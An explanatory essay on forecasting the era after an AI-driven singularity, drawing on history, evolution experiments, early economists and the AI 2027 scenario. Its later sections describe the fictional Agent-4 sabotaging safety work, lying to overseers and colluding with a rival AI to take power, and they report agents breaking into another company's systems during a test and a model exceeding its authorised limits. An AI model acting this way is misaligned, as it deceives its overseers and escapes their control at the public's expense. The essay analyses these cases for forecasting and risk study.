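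Alesina and colleagues combined records of how ethnic groups traditionally farmed with data on where their descendants live now. In a comparison of 165 countries, with allowance for income, climate, early political development and other factors, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was about 12.4 percentage points lower if everyone's ancestors had used the plough than if nobody's had. A typical difference between countries in plough use (one standard deviation, or 0.472 on a scale from 0 to 1) went with a drop of

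12.4 × 0.472 ≈ 5.85 percentage points

against an average of 51 per cent.

"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" tries to rule out the possibility that societies which already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. Ploughing helps wheat, barley and rye much more than sorghum and millet, and people's beliefs do not determine where the soil and climate suit each crop. Places suited to wheat, barley and rye were more likely to adopt the plough and have less equal attitudes towards women today. The results were similar for the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, even though they had grown up under the same laws as their neighbours.

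Knowing how a country's ancestors farmed helps a forecaster only a little. Adding plough use raised the share of variation the model explained from 34 to 40 per cent, which would shrink the errors of a forecaster who already knew the other factors by about 5 per cent. Comparisons within countries gave mixed results. When Alesina and colleagues compared districts, the effect on women's work almost vanished, though the effect on attitudes remained. When they used census data on 4.5 million women of known ethnic group in eight countries, the effect on women's work was about 4 percentage points.

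Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, doubt that data of this kind can show even that much. Neighbouring countries tend to be alike in almost everything, so Sweden, Norway and Denmark are not three independent pieces of evidence. Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each town values for two unrelated variables, both of which varied smoothly from place to place. The usual test found a significant link between the variables in 38 per cent of cases, instead of the expected 5 per cent or so.

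They then reanalysed 30 studies from leading journals which claim that the distant past shapes the present. After they allowed for regional patterns and similarities between neighbouring places, only two studies' results were still significant at the usual 5 per cent level. In the plough study, the probability of a result that strong arising by chance rose from less than 0.1 per cent to 18 per cent. Kelly had reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Understanding Persistence*, where simple checks on 25 studies typically more than halved the size of the effects.

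Conley and Kelly stress that a real effect can lose its statistical significance if the data are too poor to show it. They also reanalysed only one main comparison from each paper, so they did not directly test the evidence on immigrants' children. That evidence is harder to dismiss, but it may have the same problem, because the countries the families came from are also neighbours. It is reasonable to believe that the plough had some lasting effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

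Women's participation in the labour force has recently changed by much more than the supposed effect of thousands of years of ploughing. Among American women aged 35 to 44, it rose by 21 percentage points between 1950 and 1970, from 25 to 46 per cent, according to figures that Alesina and colleagues quote.

Who holds power at the start can have a clearer effect, at least for a few generations. In August 1945 two American officers, working quickly from a map, proposed dividing Korea into Soviet and American zones at the 38th parallel, and the Soviet Union accepted. The people on both sides shared a language, a history and a culture. Today both Koreas have cities, factories, mass schooling and large armies, as one would expect of industrial societies. But average income is more than twenty times higher in the South, where people can also vote their government out. As with Maxwell's traveller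 on the watershed, a small difference in starting position led to very different outcomes.

Korea is one case, though, and covers about eighty years. No ruler has had an agent that could preserve his aims exactly, so we can learn from history how fast values fade when people pass them on, but very little about an AGI that enforces a constitution.

### Replaying evolution in bacteria

Historians cannot repeat the division of Korea a hundred times and count the results. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined a test of this kind for the history of life. He wrote that if life's history were replayed from an earlier point, evolution would go "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, 2016).

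The biologist Richard Lenski began the best-known test in 1988 by starting twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor and keeping them in identical flasks. Every day his team moves a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply until the sugar runs out. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample that can later be revived.

The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. They all came to grow much faster than their ancestor, and their cells became larger. But the liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. No population evolved the ability to use it for more than 30,000 generations. By generation 31,500, one had, and its numbers rose sharply. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that this happened after 15 years and that the other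 eleven still could not use citrate after 30.

That population may have been lucky and hit on an extremely rare mutation that any of the twelve could have had at any time, or its earlier history may have prepared the way. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations using frozen cells from different dates in the experiment. If luck alone was the explanation, cells from every date should be equally likely to produce citrate users. The researchers found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among another 9 trillion descended from cells of the first 15,000 generations. Cells from later dates did produce some, although rarely. Blount and his colleagues concluded that at least one preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000, long before anyone could see its effect.

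The ancestor might still have been able to do it at a very low rate. When an event fails to happen in *n* trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*. For the ancestor this gives

3 ÷ 8.4 trillion ≈ 1 in 2.8 trillion

so the experiment shows that the step was very rare from the original start, but not that it was impossible.

*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that such dependence can arise because some mutations help only in cells that already carry certain others, so the order in which mutations occur matters. Leon and colleagues add that timing also matters, because a new ability can lose out while more useful mutations are still spreading. The population therefore had to keep its potential to evolve the ability until that competition died down.

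*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) disputes the lesson about history. Minnich and Hovde had worked on an earlier experiment in which *E. coli* spent much longer with citrate as the main remaining food, and bacteria that could use it appeared within about 100 generations. Both results can be correct, because the bacteria in Lenski's flasks get fresh sugar every day, so the pressure to use citrate is weak and evolving that ability depends heavily on earlier accidents. Under strong and steady pressure, many starting points lead quickly to the same ability. This fits the argument about competition between colonists, in which starting conditions lose importance only if selection is strong and lasts long enough.

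A second replay of the same population had a different result. After citrate use evolved, the cells that could not use citrate survived alongside those that could for more than 10,000 generations, and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, expected to find that the citrate users had become good enough competitors to drive the others out. They revived one sample from less than 500 generations before the extinction and another from several thousand generations earlier, and ran each 20 times for 500 generations. The cells that could not use citrate survived in all 40 runs. They could also re-establish themselves when the team put some back into the population that had lost them. Turner and colleagues concluded that a rare laboratory accident probably caused the extinction.

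The two replays match a distinction between two kinds of contingency in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023). An outcome can be contingent because it depends on the state that came before, or because the same state can lead to different outcomes. In the table of starting conditions and eras, the first kind makes the rows differ, so it helps to find out which row applies. The second kind spreads out the probabilities within a row, and no knowledge of the start will help. Citrate use is mainly the first kind. The extinction is the second, because even someone with a complete frozen copy of the population would have predicted it wrongly.

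Other experiments suggest that history affects the details more than the overall result. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) found that the viruses' past affected which genes changed, but not how the viruses ended up performing. On a much larger scale, Simon Conway Morris argued in *Evolution* (2010) that life keeps arriving at the same solutions. He gave the example of the rotating tail that many microbes use to swim, which evolved independently in bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of life.

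Bacteria do not plan, make treaties or try to keep the future as they want it, so we cannot use their rates of convergence to predict those of the next era. The method is still useful, because the replays show what evidence we would need to separate luck from dependence on starting conditions. Nobody will have that evidence for a singularity, because nobody can rerun it from a saved earlier state.

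### What the first economists expected of industry

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines first went into commercial use. Smith was well placed to notice them, because Watt had made instruments at the University of Glasgow while Smith taught there, and the book opens with a description of how ten men in a small workshop could make 48,000 pins a day by dividing the work.

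Smith nevertheless expected growth to end. He thought that a country would eventually acquire "that full complement of riches" which its soil, climate and position allowed, and that wages and profits would then both be very low. He suggested that China might have reached this point long before. He also observed that British manufacturers had settled mainly in the coal districts, but he explained this largely by the price of heating, since workers who could keep warm cheaply would work for less. He knew that glass and iron makers needed coal too, but he did not see coal as a way to grow beyond the limits set by the soil.

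The historian E. A. Wrigley considered the failure to see coal's importance the great blind spot of the early economists. They reasoned correctly that land would set a limit, because nearly everything came from it, including food, wool, timber and most fuel. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal burned in England and Wales would have required woodland equal to about a third of their total area by 1800, and about one and a half times their total area by 1850. Coal was the condition that mattered most, and it was already in place and easy to see, but people thought of it as a cheaper kind of firewood.

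Thomas Malthus made the argument about limits precise in 1798. He assumed that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, as it had in North America. He thought the food supply might double in the first 25 years, but after that it could grow by at most the same amount every 25 years. Starting from 7 million people in Britain, he got the following figures.

| Years from the start | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
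|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus forecast that hunger, disease, vice and late marriage would keep the population from reaching 112 million by holding it to what the food supply could support, and that most people would therefore stay poor. The census counted 10.5 million people in Great Britain in 1801 and 37 million in 1901. People in 1901 were much better off than their great-grandparents had been, and they ate a good deal of foreign grain brought by rail and steamship.

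Malthus's theory describes the farming era rather well, which is why De Long could estimate early output from population. But the theory stopped applying just as Malthus worked it out. He knew that couples could limit their families by marrying later, but he did not imagine that richer people would choose to have far fewer children, or that they would do so using contraception, which he disapproved of.

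David Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy* (1817) shows most clearly how a forecast can be wrong even when its author knows the right conditions. In a made-up example of his reasoning, a worker on the best land produces 100 bushels of grain a year and needs 60 to live, which leaves a profit of 40. As the population grows, farmers have to use worse land, where a worker produces only 80 and the profit is 20. Farmers then compete for the best land until its rent reaches 20, which lowers their profit there to 20 as well. When they have to farm land that yields only 60 per worker, profit falls to zero, nobody has a reason to invest, and growth stops.

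Ricardo wrote that this fall in profits "is happily checked at repeated intervals" by better machinery and discoveries in agriculture, and he campaigned for freer grain imports, which could also prevent it. In the example, a 25 per cent improvement in yields raises 80 bushels back to 100 and restores the profit of 40. The outcome therefore depends on whether improvements outpace the growing shortage of good land. Ricardo's theory included both, and he did not think the end of growth was near, but he expected the shortage of land to outweigh improvements eventually. For two centuries, improvements have instead been faster. He misjudged the relative size of the two effects, which he could not have worked out from his principles alone.

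Ricardo did better on how machinery affects workers, a question that is now topical. In 1821 he added a chapter withdrawing his earlier view that machinery benefits everyone, and concluded that it could seriously harm workers. British wages did lag far behind output per worker until about 1840, but then they caught up. His forecast would therefore have seemed right after twenty years but wrong after eighty.

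Smith also made a successful forecast about American growth. He thought America might produce more tax revenue than Britain in little more than a century, and that the seat of a united empire would then naturally move there. The empire split, but the American economy overtook the British one in the 1870s. Smith based this forecast on growth rates, so he didn't need to know how the new era would work.

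The Marquis de Condorcet foresaw the industrial era more accurately than any of the three economists. In a book published in 1795, after his death, he predicted the end of slavery, equal rights for women, insurance for the old, far more productive farming and smaller families by choice. He also expected war and superstition to fade and the human lifespan to lengthen without a fixed limit. Malthus wrote his essay partly to refute him.

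Condorcet's success doesn't show that informed people could have forecast the era, because we pick him out from many visionaries for how much of what he said came true. A careful reader in 1800 who compared the two books would probably have sided with Malthus, who had the better argument and centuries of evidence. Forecasters now have one advantage over that reader. They know that growth can speed up sharply and stay fast, because it has done so once since people began to keep good records.

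## Which conditions change the forecast, and whether they can be known in time

Ricardo's theory contained both forces that shaped the industrial era, but he misjudged their relative strength. Someone forecasting the era after a singularity can make the same mistake. One way to guard against it is to vary one starting condition, hold the others fixed and see how much the forecast changes. If AI causes the singularity, as now seems likely, four conditions matter most: how fast the transition runs, how many rivals take part, whether the machines pursue their makers' aims, and who owns the machines.

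### Speed and the number of rivals

The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader grows while it lasts. Suppose that two countries, A and B, have economies of equal size that double every 15 years. A gets machines that can do nearly all human work in January, and B gets them in July. B hardly grows in between. If the new kind of economy doubles every *D* months, then by July

A's output ÷ B's output ≈ 2^(6/*D*)

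With a doubling time of a year, A is about 1.4 times as large as B. With a doubling time of a month, it is 2⁶ = 64 times as large. From July both grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays constant. Hanson's baseline for an economy of ems is a doubling at least every month. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario by a team of forecasters, gives a doubling time of about a year for a robot economy that does not trade with people.

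The table shows how many times larger than its rival the leader becomes.

| Doubling time | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.004 | 1.008 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 1 month | 2 | 4 | 64 |

A country 1.4 times as large as its rival still has to bargain with it, but one 64 times as large may not have to. If a country must be ten times as large as its rival to dominate it, it needs a head start of log₂(10), or about 3.3, doubling times. That is a little over three months if the economy doubles monthly, more than three years if it doubles yearly, and about 50 years at today's rate of growth.

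The calculation assumes that A's success does not help B. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* (a singleton is a single agent that controls everything) gives several reasons why it might. The leader may earn most by selling its methods or renting out its AI, and a rival with money can then use the best available system to build its own. Secrets also leak, and copying something that works is quicker than discovering it. The leader pulls away if much of its progress stays in-house and it switches its AI from earning money to improving itself. Even if the leader sells all its advances, returns could rise so fast that one project owns most of the economy before the others can adjust.

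More rivals usually mean a shorter lead. Suppose that every rival is between 0 and 12 months behind, with all delays equally likely. The nearest of *n* rivals is 12/(*n* + 1) months behind on average, which is six months with one rival and two months with five. If each economy doubles monthly, a six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as large as its nearest rival, while a two-month lead makes it only four times as large.

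The leader also needs a reason to use its advantage. In Hoffman's model, one agent attacks another when the spoils are worth more than anything else it could gain with the same effort. Among humans the spoils are often poor, because much of people's value lies in their ability to work, and conquest destroys a lot of that. An AI could put captured computers to its own use. But if the leader, A, is 64 times as large as its rival, B, and doubles every month, it grows by B's entire output in about 16 hours, so it would have little reason to attack B for its wealth. It might still attack to remove a future threat, or to get land and sunlight, which growth cannot supply.

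So far, both sides have grown equally fast once they had the machines. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company grows faster because it has twice as much computing power as its Chinese rival. In August 2027, AI makes the American company's research 25 times as fast and the rival's 10 times as fast. At those rates, the gap widens every month by as much research as would take 15 months without AI, although the Chinese company is only two months behind by the calendar.

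By early 2026, several companies were competing for the lead in the real race. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the story with two main changes, one of which gives the leader two strong competitors, each a month behind. A one-month lead leaves very little time to stop and check whether a new system is safe.

### Whether the machines do what their makers want

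In *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, so Agent-4 cares about succeeding at them and treats the company's written principles as a nuisance. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging work on AI safety, but the evidence is circumstantial. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one of the story's two endings and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

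If the committee continues, Agent-4 designs a successor whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The successor wins the trust of nearly everyone in government, then makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart at humanity's expense. If the committee slows down, engineers cut the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. They question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. Then they build a less capable system that reasons in readable English, and work up to a superintelligence that follows its makers' aims.

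| | After the vote to continue | After the vote to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Robots build factories in special zones, then almost everywhere | Robots build factories in special zones, and output soars |
| Work | Few people have useful work, and most live on a generous basic income | AI does more and more of the work, and many people live on a basic income |
| America and China | Their AIs negotiate a treaty and design a joint AI to enforce it | The same |
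| Space | Robots spread through the solar system | People settle the solar system |
| Whose aims count | Those of the AIs | Those of the few people who control the AIs |
| Humanity | Nearly everyone dies in 2030 | Most people are well off |

A forecaster who did not know the result of the vote could still get the first four rows roughly right. The vote decides the last two, which matter most to the people concerned. This fits the earlier conclusion that the outward shape of an era is easier to predict than its values, but the evidence is weak because one team wrote both endings. The similarities may only reflect what that team believes about growth and treaties.

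The vote is also not the only difference between the endings. In the first, the company's quick repairs fail, and in the second, more careful repairs succeed. Suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance that Agent-4 has harmful aims, that quick repairs would work one time in ten, and that careful ones would work six times in ten. The probability that people stay in control is then

after a vote to continue: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

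after a vote to slow down: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

With these invented numbers the vote is worth 25 percentage points, much less than the contrast between the endings suggests.

Rivals reduce its value further. OpenBrain loses its lead if it slows down, and the Chinese system turns out to have harmful aims in both endings. Suppose that a delay lets the rival win with probability *q*, that people lose control if it does, and that OpenBrain would certainly win without a delay. The second figure becomes 0.8 × (1 − *q*), which falls below 0.55 once *q* is greater than about 0.31. Slowing down is therefore much the safer choice for a developer with a long lead, but may be the more dangerous one for a developer whose rival is a month behind. The good ending depends on the vote and also on the American government's decision to take over most of the computers of OpenBrain's domestic competitors,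 which solves the problem by raising the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

If the repairs succeed, the forecaster needs to know whom the machines obey. Some members of the committee fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because a system that reasons in readable English could not easily hide a secret loyalty. The committee then requires all its members to agree to any change to the AI's principles, and lets every member read the others' conversations with it. Much of the future depends on the internal rules of this group of 10 to 20 people. If the repairs fail, these rules hardly matter, and the forecaster should study what the training rewarded.

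### Who owns the machines, and whether they still need everyone else

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that most people could lose their influence even if AI systems obey their owners and nobody seizes power. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, institutions will have less reason to serve those interests. Nobody has to plan this, because each government or company that replaces people with AI becomes more competitive.

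*AI 2027* describes a similar situation in its better ending, where almost all government revenue comes from the AI companies, as in a poor country with giant oil fields. A strike by ordinary workers would then cost the government very little. People can still vote, but the original reasons for giving them the vote may no longer apply.

Ownership matters more once wages no longer provide much income. Suppose two families own machines that earn the same return, but one reinvests 90 per cent of it and the other 60 per cent. At a return of 5 per cent a year, their fortunes grow by 4.5 and 3 per cent, and the ratio between them doubles every 48 years. At 50 per cent, which an explosive economy might produce, the ratio doubles in just over six years. Today a family that owns nothing can save from its wages, which works against this trend. Without wages, it would have nothing to invest unless somebody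 gave it a share. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, therefore expect wealth to become far more unequal once machines can replace workers, and propose a worldwide tax on capital.

Unequal wealth need not mean poverty. If world output doubles every year for ten years, it ends up 1,024 times as large, and a 1 per cent tax on it would raise about ten times its present level. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, everyone has enough, although goods that stay scarce, such as penthouses in Manhattan, become unaffordable. The owners of the machines could make everyone else comfortable at little cost. If they no longer needed workers or feared voters, however, that comfort would depend on their goodwill or on earlier rules that someone could still enforce.

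One reply is that obedient AI would also help ordinary people, since everyone could have an excellent adviser to explain what is happening and how to organise against it. In the story, people have such an adviser on their phones, but it tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics", and the government's AI is good at smoothing over dissent. The reply is stronger if people own their advisers and can run them on their own computers than if a few companies or a government can change their answers.

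If we hold speed, rivals and alignment fixed, a change in ownership hardly affects the forecast of growth, but it does change the forecast of institutions, especially of who gets a say in them.

### Sorting futures by their conditions

Cascio's 2009 talk, in which the outcome depends on how recklessly developers compete, was an early attempt to sort singularities in this way. He had used a similar method in 2007 for the metaverse, a general name for virtual worlds and digital layers over the real one. In an account published by the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, he describes how his team chose two scales. One ran from tools that augment the real world to systems that simulate new ones, and the other from technologies of personal identity to technologies that monitor and control our surroundings. Pairing the ends of the two scales gave four futures.

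Cascio called such scenarios provocations rather than predictions. A planner can take one strategy and ask how well it would work in each of the four futures. *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009) likewise warns that scenario work is not a forecasting method, and recommends it as a way to prepare minds.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* uses two conditions that also matter in the arithmetic of leads: the speed of progress and whether one actor or several develop advanced AI. Two yes-or-no conditions give four combinations, but the Centre describes five scenarios with two endings each, so someone who knew both conditions would still face more than one possible outcome.

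Adding conditions narrows the possible outcomes but quickly makes the table harder to use. Four conditions give 16 cells if each has two possible values, and 81 if each has three. The forecaster also has to get every condition right. If she is 80 per cent sure of each of four independent conditions, the chance that she is right about all four is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If the right cell leads to the expected era with probability 0.85, her complete forecast has a probability of about 0.35.

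### Maxwell's watershed

Maxwell's image of a traveller on a watershed comes from an essay he delivered in Cambridge on 11 February 1873. Lewis Campbell and William Garnett printed it in *The Life of James Clerk Maxwell*. Its original title is a question about whether the progress of physics favours determinism over free will.

In *Determinism and Free Will*, Maxwell calls a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state leads only to an infinitely small change later, and unstable if such a change can make a finite difference within a finite time. Approximate knowledge of the present is not enough to predict an unstable system, and our knowledge is nearly always approximate.

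Fast growth makes the contest between AI developers harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster estimates that developer A is one month ahead of developer B, but could be wrong by two months in either direction. If the economy doubles yearly, A will end up between 0.94 and 1.19 times as large as B, and the error hardly matters. If it doubles monthly, A will end up between half as large and eight times as large, so the forecaster can't tell which of them will be in charge. She would need a more precise estimate of the lead and would have less time to make it.

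But Maxwell also wrote that singular points are isolated and take up no appreciable part of our lives, so people can often predict human conduct. He thought prediction worked best for crowds and for individuals of settled character.

The vote in *AI 2027* shows why the size of a group matters. Suppose each of ten committee members independently votes to continue with probability 0.51. The committee has a 0.40 probability of voting to continue, 0.35 of voting to slow down and 0.25 of a tie. If a million people vote independently with the same probability, a majority to continue is practically certain. A committee is also predictable when its members lean strongly the same way. If each votes to continue with probability 0.9, the chance of at least six votes to continue is 99.8 per cent. A real crowd is less predictable because voters influence one another, but it is still much easier to forecast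 than a divided committee.

Concentrated power has opposite effects on prediction before and after the transition. The aims of a single ruler or a small committee may be a good guide to the era that follows, but it is hard to predict who will sit on the committee and how they will vote. If power is spread over millions of people, a forecaster can predict the start better, but she has no single set of aims from which to predict what comes next.

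### Moving the uncertainty

Maxwell's argument suggests that conditional forecasts may only move the uncertainty from the era to its starting conditions. The invented table of four starting conditions and four eras shows that this could happen. The four conditions are equally likely, so a forecaster must resolve 2 bits of uncertainty to learn which one holds, but learning it removes only about 1.15 bits of uncertainty about the era.

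Forecasting from conditions can still be worth doing if the conditions are easier to find out than the era that follows. They come earlier, so a forecaster does not have to look as far ahead. They concern companies, governments and machines that people can already describe, whereas the next era may contain things nobody has a word for. People can also choose some of the conditions. A committee member with the deciding vote, for example, does not have to predict her vote and can use a conditional forecast to decide it.

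A forecast is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes in October 2027. If it votes to continue, December is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control. Someone who learns the result in November knows what is coming and has a few weeks to act.

### The record of long-range forecasts

If the transition is decades away, even its starting conditions have to be forecast far in advance. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why we know so little about how well people make such forecasts. Optimists cite a few old predictions that look prescient, pessimists cite a few that failed badly, and a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results.

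*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would shift.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to show which group did better.

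Errors grew with time, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The study's fitted trend puts the average score for borders at around 0.16 after 25 years. Nine of the 40 cases had changed by then. A person who had somehow known that number in advance, and gave every case the same probability, would have scored

0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 0.17

The forecasters knew something about which borders would change, but not much when forecasting 25 years ahead. They also did not know in advance how many would change, which makes their result a little more impressive.

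The evidence is thin because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they had to answer quickly, and 65 per cent of all the answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, whereas the lead in AI research can pass from one group to another within months.

Tetlock and colleagues also asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Specialists may therefore be good at forecasting within an era but no better than anyone else at foreseeing the event that ends it.

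Discussion does not necessarily resolve disagreements about the forecast. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) discuss threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. This makes expert opinion harder to use as a measure of the starting conditions, because the forecaster first has to decide which experts to believe.

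### The conditions in late 2026

The leading developers appear to be close together. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 7 September 2026 with 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Xiaomi gives 46 points to its own best model, which anyone can download. A gap in points does not convert neatly into a lead in months, and the index covers only models that outsiders can test. It does not cover, for example, the unreleased OpenAI model that wrote the 722 mathematical manuscripts the company published on 6 October. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell which company is ahead when unreleased models are included.

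Evidence has grown over the past year that AI systems do not always keep to their makers' aims. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to understand how the test was scored. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Such an excessive interest in scoring well resembles the fault that *AI 2027* gives Agent-4, but it does not show that today's systems have long-term plans. OpenAI also noticed the newer model's behaviour and held it back, which is some evidence that humans can keep control.

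Most of the evidence on speed comes from AI companies. Anthropic says Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but the ratings came from its own models. People still do most of the world's paid work. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, although employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. People therefore still have much of the bargaining power that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts they will lose.

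In September several people tried to change the starting conditions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

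If every developer slowed down equally, the advantage of being first would shrink. A slowdown that lengthened the economy's doubling time from a month to a year would reduce the advantage of a six-month lead from 64-fold to 1.4-fold. If only one developer slowed down, the main effect might be to change who wins.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Neither step changes the number of rivals, and Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI.

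The United States and China agreed in late September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The agreement falls far short of the jointly enforced treaty in *AI 2027*, but it could still change the forecast, because a government that can ask its rival about an alarming event is less likely to assume the worst and rush its own AI development.

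Experts disagree widely about how much time is left. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. As of July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events, and the Institute's standard for AGI is particularly demanding.

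If Clark is right, a forecaster can largely work from today's companies, governments and owners, but if the median expert is right, she has to predict the starting conditions 24 years ahead. That is nearly as far as the longest forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues have been able to score. The starting conditions could also include companies that don't exist yet, as OpenAI and Anthropic didn't 24 years ago.
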